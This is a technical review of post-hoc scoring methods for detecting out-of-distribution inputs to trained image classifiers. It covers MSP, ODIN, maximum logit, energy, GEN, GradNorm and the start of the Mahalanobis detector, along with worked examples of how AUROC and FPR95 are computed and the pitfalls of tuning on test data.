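# Post-hoc scoring methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to a fixed classifier

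## What a post-hoc detector is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns every input it receives to one of a fixed list of classes. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model trained to recognise certain kinds of skin lesion. In a clinic, the model may receive a picture of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and it will still return a lesion type.

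An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution and classes of the training data. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an anomaly, and its true class is usually not one of the training classes. The distinction depends more on an input's class than on its appearance. For example, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a large comparison of detection methods, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier that has a dog class.

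Post-hoc methods work on a classifier that has already been trained. They leave its weights unchanged and compute a numerical score from its outputs, its internal features or its gradients (the rates at which an output changes with the input or the weights). The score should be high for ID inputs and low for anomalies.

### Why a classifier can be confident about an unknown class

A neural-network classifier works in two stages. A feature extractor $h$ turns the input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the penultimate features, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. A final linear layer then holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and produces one raw output per class, the logit:

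$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and people commonly read that probability as the classifier's confidence.

The probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so none is left for "something else". They also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 6, 1 and 0 give the first class 99.1%, and so do logits of 2, −3 and −4, although every logit is 4 lower. High confidence therefore means that one class has a much higher logit than the others, which can happen by accident for an input from an unknown class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Its training encourages it to learn only features that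 distinguish the two. If an airplane happens to show some of those features, the classifier labels it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

The exponential in the softmax makes overconfidence worse by raising the top probability quickly as the gaps between logits grow. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 66.5%, and multiplying them by five raises it to 99.3% without changing the order of the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blamed the exponential's fast growth for much of the overconfidence they observed. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, compared with 86% for real digits that it misclassified.

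In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence need not fade with distance from the training data. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, then beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays in a single region, so each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$. Under a mild condition on the weights, for almost every $x$ one class's logit has the largest slope. Its lead over the others then grows without limit, and the softmax probability of that class tends to 1 as $\alpha x$ moves arbitrarily far from any training example. Hein and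 colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded.

### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. It accepts the input $x$ as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x) \geq \tau$ and flags it as an anomaly otherwise. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) use this convention in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that anomalies get high scores, but the two forms are equivalent. In the rest of this report, a high score means that the input is more like the training data.

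The oldest of the modern scores is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline for others to beat:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

Although the researchers had just shown that softmax probabilities are a poor guide to confidence, they proposed using them for detection because a detector only needs to rank inputs. If noise gets an average probability of 91% and real digits usually get more, a high enough threshold will still catch much of the noise.

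A post-hoc detector works without retraining the classifier, which matters when training is expensive or when somebody else did it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, add that there are countless possible anomalies, so a training set meant to cover them would never be complete. Leaving the classifier unchanged also preserves its accuracy on ID inputs. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, all twenty post-hoc methods evaluated on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, have the same accuracy as the underlying classifier, 77.25%. The twelve methods that alter the training and have an accuracy reported there were all less accurate, by 0.05 percentage points (VOS) to more than 15 (CSI).

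A post-hoc detector leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but not that of the whole system. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects the other 5%, including some that the classifier would have labeled correctly. Some scores are also slow to compute. Zhang and colleagues measured almost no extra running time for MSP, but increases of orders of magnitude for some more elaborate methods.

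### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results. Suppose a detector has given these scores to five ID inputs and five anomalies:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.91, 0.50 |
| Anomalies | 0.90, 0.72, 0.65, 0.45, 0.40 |

AUROC is the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of anomalies that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random anomaly. The table has five ID inputs and five anomalies, which form 25 pairs. The first four ID inputs score higher than all five anomalies, which accounts for 20 pairs. The last ID input, at 0.50, scores higher than only the anomalies at 0.45 and 0.40. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

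FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. In most papers on detection methods, ID inputs are the positives, so FPR95 is the share of anomalies the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With five ID inputs, no threshold gives exactly 95%. A common rule, which the software package probably follows, is to take the first threshold at which the rate reaches at least 95%. Here that means accepting all five ID inputs, which puts the threshold at 0.50. Three of the five anomalies score above 0.50, so FPR95 is 60%.

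That FPR95 is due to a single ID input that scored only 0.50. If it had scored 0.70, FPR95 would have dropped to 40%, while AUROC would have risen only from 88% to 92%. AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD inputs, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. A method can therefore improve one measure a lot and the other only a little.

FPR95 depends on which class is counted as positive. Some authors count the anomalies as positives, so the threshold must flag 95% of anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. In the example, the detector must then flag every input scoring up to 0.90, including one of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 is 20%. With ID inputs as the positives, the same ten scores give 60%. AUROC is 88% under both conventions because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every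 comparison unchanged.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers count ID inputs as positive, some count OOD inputs as positive, and others leave the choice unstated. Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as positive in their paper on ODIN, one of the best-known successors to MSP, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive in the OpenOOD benchmark. The FPR95 values in the ODIN and OpenOOD tables therefore measure different quantities and are not directly comparable.

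The conventions also differ in the data a user needs to set the threshold. When ID inputs are the positives, ID scores alone determine the threshold, so it is the same for every kind of anomaly. When anomalies are the positives, the threshold varies with the anomalies in the test set, and a user who has not yet seen any could not set it.

MSP did fairly well by these measures. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 90% for noise against handwritten digits, the same noise that had received 91% confidence. The AUROC was 95% for photographs of scenes against CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. MSP did worse when the anomalies resembled the training data. With a classifier of newsgroup posts, it reached 75% on subjects left out of training. With a model that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, it reached 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, which read more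 like newspapers.

Li and colleagues attribute such failures to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. MSP and related scores measure uncertainty about which known label is right, not about whether any known label is right. A photograph showing objects from several known classes can therefore score like an anomaly even though its contents are familiar. In their tests, logit-based scores separated such ImageNet photographs from anomalies with an AUROC of only about 60%. Mistaking anomalies for familiar inputs is at least as common. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, these scores had an average FPR95 above 60%, with ID inputs as positives, so they accepted most anomalies.

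### The image collections

Most evidence on post-hoc methods comes from image classifiers and a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-200 is a subset covering 200 of those categories. To test a detector, researchers mix test images from the collection the classifier was trained on with images from other collections that share no classes with it. Zhang and colleagues chose the following sets for OpenOOD, and many later authors have adopted them.

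| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Tuning anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Images held out from OpenImage-O |

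MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, Textures contains surface patterns, and Places365 contains scenes. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-picked images. iNaturalist shows plants and animals, and OpenImage-O comes from a general collection of photographs.

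Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it, but papers draw the line between them in different ways. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD images as those that also differ in visual style. Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR sets by content. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for similarity to be a meaningful criterion, so there they sorted by how well existing detectors had done, which makes near-OOD harder on ImageNet partly by definition.

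Older results also call for caution. Liang and colleagues tested on resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a dataset of scenes. Zhang and colleagues dropped both because the resizing had left visible artefacts, which a detector can respond to regardless of what the images show.

### Threshold, fitted statistics and hyperparameters

A detector needs several numbers before it can run. They differ in the data required to set them, though discussions of "tuning" often lump them together.

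One can set the threshold with only ID data by running the detector on ID images held out of training and picking the score that 95% of them meet or exceed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also allow a separate set of validation anomalies to be used for choosing the threshold, but they require that the test anomalies not be used and that the threshold be the same for all test sets.

Scores that use statistics fitted after training also need only ID data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores that can be computed from a single input, such as MSP, from scores that first require a pass over ID examples after training. For instance, a method may compute the average feature vector of each class from labeled ID images, then score an input by its distance from the nearest average.

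Hyperparameters are settings of the score itself that someone chooses by search or by hand, such as a temperature that divides the logits before the softmax. The best setting is usually the one with the best AUROC or FPR95, and neither can be computed without anomalies. The method ReAct caps unusually large features at a fixed level, set by a percentile of the features of ID images. That level is a fitted statistic, but the choice of percentile is a hyperparameter. Guglielmo and Masana observe that methods of this family typically need a set of anomalies to settle such choices.

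In early work, those anomalies came from the test data. For each anomaly set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images, chose the detector settings with the lowest FPR95 on them, and tested on the remaining images. Zhang and colleagues list this among the field's erroneous practices and require that the anomalies used for tuning come from classes that do not appear in the test. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the same rule and holds out 1,000 ID images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet.

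Using separate classes for tuning and testing is an improvement, but the tuning anomalies still resemble some of the test anomalies. For the CIFAR classifiers, the tuning anomalies come from Tiny ImageNet, as does one of the two near-OOD test sets. For the ImageNet classifiers, they come from OpenImage-O, which is also a far-OOD test set. Someone using a detector in a hospital or on a road cannot assume that the anomalies there will resemble the ones used for tuning.

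Researchers disagree about whether the choice of tuning anomalies matters. Liang and colleagues wrote that it "appears to be unimportant" for ODIN. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several recent detectors on different anomaly sets and found that FPR95 could shift enough to change the detectors' ranking. If the ranking depends on the tuning set, part of a published gain over MSP may come from a chance similarity between the tuning and test anomalies. The central question about post-hoc detectors is how much of such a gain remains when the anomalies met in use differ from the tuning anomalies.

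## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs and gradients

MSP keeps only the largest of the classifier's probabilities, and the softmax has already removed the logits' overall level. Its early successors use more of what the classifier computes: the other logits, the logits' overall level, or the gradients.

### ODIN: a temperature and a small change to the image

Liang and colleagues released ODIN in 2017 and presented it at ICLR in 2018. The method adds two things to MSP and runs in three steps.

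1. Run the image $x$ through the classifier, divide every logit by a temperature $T$, and apply the softmax:

$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

2. Take the class $\hat y$ with the largest probability and compute the gradient of $\log p_{\hat y}(x;T)$ with respect to the pixels. Then move every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises that probability:

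$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

3. Run the altered image $\tilde x$ through the classifier, again with temperature $T$. The largest probability is the score.

ODIN therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image, while MSP needs one forward pass. ODIN uses the altered image only for detection and still takes the class label from the original. Step 2 reverses a known attack that makes small changes to the pixels to lower the probability of the correct class until the classifier makes a mistake.

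### Why a high temperature changes the ranking

Dividing all logits by the same number cannot change which class wins. It can change which of two images gets the higher score, and Liang and colleagues used a Taylor expansion to show how. Let $K$ be the number of classes, $U_1$ the average gap between the top logit and each of the others, and $U_2$ the average of the squared gaps. Then

$$\frac{1}{p_{\hat y}(x;T)} = \sum_k e^{-(z_{\hat y}-z_k)/T} \approx K - \frac{(K-1)\,U_1}{T} + \frac{(K-1)\,U_2}{2T^2}$$

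When $T$ is large, the last term is negligible, so the score rises with $U_1$ alone. Liang and colleagues proved that without the pixel change, the detection error converges to that of a detector that uses $U_1$ as its score. This fits their experiments, in which raising $T$ above about 100 made little difference.

Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats, cars and trucks gives a photograph of a dog the logits 10, 8, 0 and 0, because dogs resemble cats more than vehicles, and gives an anomaly the logits 5, 1, 1 and 1. MSP is 0.88 for the dog and 0.95 for the anomaly, so it wrongly ranks the anomaly as more familiar. The average gap between the top logit and the others is 7.3 for the dog and 4 for the anomaly, so a high temperature puts them in the right order. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real outputs. The lower logits were more spread out on familiar images, which lowers an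 image's score at $T = 1$ but stops mattering at high $T$.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later proposed LogitGap, whose basic form is exactly the limiting score $U_1$. They also proved that above a certain temperature $T$, LogitGap accepts no more anomalies than the softmax score does, and they wrote that its advantage grows with $T$. The proof for ODIN implies the opposite in the limit, because the two scores' rankings become the same as $T$ grows. LogitGap does add a cut-off $N$, so that only the $N$ largest logits enter the average.

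### What the change to the pixels adds

For a small $\varepsilon$, a first-order expansion gives

$$\log p_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) \approx \log p_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T) \rVert_1$$

Each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, contributing $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of its gradient. Summed over all pixels, these contributions equal $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. The second forward pass therefore raises the score more for images whose top probability is more sensitive to the pixels. At high temperature both terms shrink in proportion to $1/T$, and ODIN ranks images approximately by $U_1 + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x U_1 \rVert_1$.

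The bonus helps only if familiar images have larger gradients than anomalies. Liang and colleagues observed this for CIFAR-10 against most of their anomaly sets, including among images with equal softmax scores. This is an empirical finding about those networks and images, and the expansion does not guarantee it. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the higher-order terms matter and detection gets worse.

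### ODIN's results and how its settings were chosen

The best-known result compares ODIN with MSP on a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, with small patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet photographs as the out-of-distribution inputs. With ID inputs as positives, FPR95 fell from 34.7% for MSP to 4.3% for ODIN, and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. On a Wide ResNet, another convolutional network, FPR95 fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

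The gains shrank when the anomalies were more like the training data:

| Training data (DenseNet) | Anomalies | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

Cropped patches are easy anomalies to detect because they show part of a scene, whereas CIFAR images show a whole object. Liang and colleagues measured a statistical distance of 0.41 between CIFAR-100 and the cropped Tiny ImageNet patches, compared with 0.057 between the 80 classes and the 20 held-out classes.

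ODIN has two hyperparameters, $T$ and $\varepsilon$. Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations, pairing ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 with 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. They picked a combination separately for each anomaly set, using 1,000 images held out from that set. The chosen temperature was 1,000 in most cases, but the chosen $\varepsilon$ varied more. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.0014 for six of the seven main anomaly sets and 0 for cropped LSUN scenes. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038.

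MSP has no such settings, so these comparisons are between a method tuned on a sample of each test set and one that was not tuned at all. The headline numbers alone don't show how much of the gain came from the formula and how much from the tuning. Liang and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they tuned on one set of anomalies and tested on others, and concluded from it that the choice of tuning anomalies hardly matters.

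### Maximum logit

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit itself:

$$S_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_k z_k(x)$$

The motivation for scoring by the largest logit is a weakness of MSP when there are many classes. Some ImageNet categories look very much alike, so the classifier may split its probability between two of them on an ordinary photograph. With logits of 8, 8 and 1, MSP is only about 0.5, which makes the image look out-of-distribution. The largest logit is still 8, the same as for an image with logits of 8, 2 and 1.

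The method has no hyperparameters, and its gains depended strongly on the data. Average AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22% on CIFAR-10, but from 76.0% to 85.8% for a network trained to recognise the 365 scene types of Places365. About half of that second gain came from one test set of computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On the hardest of the five sets, photographs of scene types missing from the training data, it rose from 61% to 64%. With an ImageNet classifier, the gain was 7 points on textures, 4 on Places365 and 2 on LSUN. Hendrycks and colleagues count anomalies as positives, so their FPR95 values are not comparable with ODIN's.

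They also objected to ODIN's tuning. They wrote that most earlier work tuned on a type of anomaly that also appeared in the test, which made the evaluation "more lenient". For this reason, they left ODIN out of their main comparison and tried it only in an appendix, combined with maximum logit. The combination requires an extra forward pass, a backward pass and two settings, and it raised AUROC only slightly, from 87.2% to 88.8% on ImageNet and from 85.8% to 86.5% on Places365.

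*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) presents maximum logit as a descendant of ODIN, on the grounds that later researchers found ODIN worked mainly because a high temperature brings the softmax score back to the logits. The Taylor argument supports this explanation only in part. The average gap $U_1$ is proportional to the top logit minus the mean of all logits, so it uses the logits but, unlike maximum logit, ignores their overall level.

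### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the maximum with a smooth version of it, the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

The name comes from physics, where low-energy states are more likely. Liu, Owens and colleagues define the energy with a minus sign and use its negative, the form above, for detection.

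Two inputs with logits of (8, 2, 1) and (2, −4, −5) have identical softmax probabilities, because the second set is the first with 6 subtracted from every logit. MSP is about 0.997 for both, but their energy scores are about 8.0 and 2.0. Liu, Owens and colleagues show a similar pair of real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

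The three scores are linked by an identity:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k z_k(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

The log of MSP is thus the maximum logit minus energy. Both tend to be high for familiar images, so much of the signal cancels. The identity also shows how close the two scores are. They are nearly equal when one class dominates. When several classes compete, energy is higher, but by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

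On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced average FPR95 over six anomaly sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, compared with 35.7% for ODIN. Average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, house numbers and textures. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell less, from 80.4% to 73.6%.

The energy score can also include a temperature, as $T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$. Liu, Owens and colleagues found that raising $T$ from 1 to 1,000 made detection worse, the reverse of what happens with ODIN. They recommended leaving it at 1, which leaves the score with no hyperparameters. The decline may be because, for large $T$, the expression approaches a constant plus the mean logit, which is a poor measure of whether any class stands out. Liang, Hou and colleagues observed that the mean logit is often similar for familiar images and anomalies. As $T$ approaches 0, the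 expression approaches the maximum logit.

### Does the energy score measure how likely an input is?

Liu, Owens and colleagues also made a theoretical claim: energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, and MSP is not. If true, this would be a strong argument, since an anomaly is naturally understood as an input that the training distribution makes unlikely. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) writes out the step behind the claim:

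$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the total of the numerator over all possible inputs. It is the same for every $x$, so ranking inputs by energy score gives the same order as ranking them by $p(x)$.

The algebra is correct, but it does not show that $p(x)$ resembles the distribution of the training images. This $p(x)$ is built from the classifier's own logits, and the identity holds even for a network with random weights. Almost any score can be turned into a density in the same way, by exponentiating it and dividing by the total.

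Ordinary training does not force the energy score to resemble the input density. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding $c(x)$ to every logit of an image leaves its probabilities and loss unchanged but shifts its energy score by $c(x)$. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every probability and still rank the same images by energy in completely different orders. For this reason, the thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) distinguishes this use of energy from full energy-based models, which are trained to model the density.

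Networks with similar classification accuracy can produce very different energies, as an experiment by Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrates. They continued training their CIFAR-10 network with an added set of anomalies and a loss that pushed the anomalies' energies away from those of the CIFAR-10 images. FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, while the classification error changed only slightly, from 5.2% to 4.9%. This changes the network's weights, so it is not a post-hoc method.

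There is still some reason to expect high energy scores on familiar images. Liu, Owens and colleagues point out that the training loss pushes the correct class's logit up and the others down. If the correct class already has the highest logit, a small change to the logits in this direction also raises their log-sum-exp. This explains high scores on training images, but it doesn't establish how images from unknown classes will score, because ordinary training doesn't use them.

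Even a model trained to fit the density may be a poor detector. Liu, Owens and colleagues cite earlier work in which deep generative models gave anomalies high likelihoods. They also tested JEM, a classifier that is also trained to model the density of its inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as anomalies, JEM's likelihood reached an AUROC of 67%, against 91% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that energy works because it approximates the density. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives a score that matches the true log-likelihood, but the derivation assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution.

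### GEN: an entropy that exaggerates small doubts

Energy needs the logits, and a commercial classifier may reveal only probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, asked how far one can get with those. Their score sums a term for each of the $M$ largest probabilities, $p_{(1)} \geq p_{(2)} \geq \dots$:

$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\big(1-p_{(m)}\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

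Without the minus sign, the sum is a generalized entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Each term is zero when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, and a small exponent $\gamma$ makes it rise steeply as the probability moves away from either value. If the top probability of a two-class classifier falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, MSP falls by about 0.01, while the entropy with $\gamma = 0.1$ rises from 0.80 to 1.26, out of a maximum of 1.74. The entropy can rank inputs differently from MSP only when there are more than two classes, because the terms of several small probabilities can then add up.

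The same sensitivity creates a problem when there are many classes. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of one in a million still contributes 0.25 to the sum. Hundreds of such classes would outweigh the few that matter, and the differences among their tiny probabilities are mostly noise. Limiting the sum to $M$ classes prevents this.

GEN therefore has two hyperparameters, $\gamma$ and $M$. According to DEEL's software documentation page *Generalized Entropy*, the method's inventors proposed $\gamma = 0.1$.

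Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GEN on six ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, and reported an average AUROC at least 3.5% better than that of the other post-hoc methods. On Swin, one of the transformers, GEN had a higher AUROC than energy on all four anomaly sets, for example 89.4% against 82.8% on textures. On ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because classifiers handle them badly, GEN had a higher AUROC than energy, 84.5% against 82.0%, but a worse FPR95, 54.0% against 45.9%.

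### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed GradNorm, which uses a gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, rather than the pixels as in ODIN. GradNorm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities are from a uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/K$. It then computes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights, which shows how strongly the divergence would respond to changes in them. The score is the L1 norm of that gradient.

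No weight actually changes, and the gradient has a simple closed form. The derivative of the divergence with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, and $z_k$ depends on the weights $w_k$ through the features $h(x)$. Multiplying the two and summing the absolute values gives

$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \lVert h(x) \rVert_1 \cdot \sum_k \left| p_k - \tfrac{1}{K} \right|$$

The score is therefore the total size of the features multiplied by the prediction's distance from uniform, so anyone with access to the features can compute it without backpropagation.

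Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on an ImageNet classifier, using iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places as anomaly sets. The average FPR95, with ID inputs as positives, was 77.0% for MSP, 73.0% for ODIN, 71.0% for energy and 54.7% for GradNorm. GradNorm's two factors did much worse when used separately, at 71.0% for the feature size and 73.2% for the distance from uniform, so the gain came from multiplying them.

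Huang and colleagues call GradNorm hyperparameter-free because they fix the temperature at 1, but the method still requires choosing a layer, a norm and a temperature. They compared alternatives on the same four anomaly sets used for the headline result, and performance varied widely. Using the weights of all layers gave an FPR95 of 69.4%. Replacing the L1 norm with the more common L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, gave 76.8%, about as bad as MSP.

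The best exponent and temperature also varied with the anomalies. Using a norm with exponent 0.8 instead of 1 would have reduced FPR95 from 61.4% to 33.4% on textures but raised it from 50.0% to 66.3% on iNaturalist. A researcher who tuned only on textures would have chosen a detector that does worse on plants and animals. A temperature of 2 did better than 1 on both scene collections and worse on the other two sets. A hyperparameter-free method leaves its user nothing to set, but its design may still have depended on the test anomalies.

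### What a comparison on one classifier can show

The scores disagree about what counts as evidence of familiarity, as the two inputs from the energy example make clear:

| Score | Settings | Logits 8, 2, 1 | Logits 2, −4, −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| ODIN at $T$ = 1,000, pixels unchanged | $T$, $\varepsilon$ | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Maximum logit | None | 8 | 2 |
| Energy | None if $T$ = 1 | 8.003 | 2.003 |
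| GEN with $\gamma$ = 0.1, all classes | $\gamma$, $M$ | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| GradNorm | Layer, norm and $T$, fixed in advance | 1.33 × feature size | 1.33 × feature size |

The papers that introduced these methods used much the same test of whether the level of the logits carries useful information. Each ran several scores on the same images with one trained classifier and tabulated the results. Because the weights and images are identical, a difference between two rows of the table comes from the scores and their settings, not from a better-trained network. The comparison is therefore sound evidence of how the scores perform with that classifier on those anomalies.

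A score's performance can vary greatly from one classifier to another. Huang and colleagues found that energy had an average FPR95 of 71.0% on one ImageNet network and 51.3% on another, with the same anomalies. That 20-point difference is larger than the 16-point difference between energy and GradNorm on the first network, although GradNorm ranked first on both. Guglielmo and Masana found an even larger spread for energy on ImageNet, with an average AUROC of 84.0% on a ResNet-50 and 59.4% on ConvNeXt-B, a more recent network.

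The ranking of scores sometimes changes between experiments. In 2020, Liu, Owens and colleagues found that energy had a lower average FPR95 than MSP on CIFAR-10 (33.0% against 51.0%). In 2025, Liang, Hou and colleagues compared the two scores on CIFAR-10 with a different network and a partly different set of anomalies, and energy did worse than MSP (48.3% against 37.2%). ODIN did worse than both, at 63.8%. The ranking of energy and MSP also reversed on Places365, which both groups used. Energy lowered FPR95 from 59.5% to 40.1% in the earlier experiment and raised it from 42.3% to 54.9% in the later one.

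Part of this reversal may come from the definition of FPR95. Liang, Hou and colleagues define it with ID inputs as positives, but they follow the OpenOOD protocol, which counts OOD inputs as positives. AUROC does not depend on this convention and shows a much smaller effect, with energy ahead of MSP by 1.0 point in 2020 and 0.2 points in 2025. In either table, FPR95 alone would suggest a far stronger conclusion about the energy score than AUROC supports.

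The settings used for the older methods also affect comparisons. In their CIFAR experiments, Huang and colleagues ran ODIN with $\varepsilon = 0.004$, citing Liang and colleagues. That was the top of the range Liang and colleagues had searched, and higher than any value they reported choosing. For CIFAR-10, they never chose more than 0.0016. ODIN might have done better with the values Liang and colleagues chose, or with a new search.

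Tuning can also help the new method, and it may have helped ODIN beat MSP. Maximum logit and energy at $T = 1$ have no settings to tune, so any gain over MSP cannot come from tuning them on the test anomalies.

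## Scores based on distance between internal features

Logit-based scores use only the output of the last layer, which reduces an input's features to one number per class. Distance-based scores compare the whole feature vector $h(x)$ with the feature vectors of the training images. They rely on the network placing the features of out-of-distribution images far from those of in-distribution images. The methods differ in how they describe the region that the training features occupy and how they measure distance from it.

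### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, described the region as a set of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, one per class. They ran the $N$ training images through the classifier and computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class. They also computed a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how features vary around their class means:

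$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

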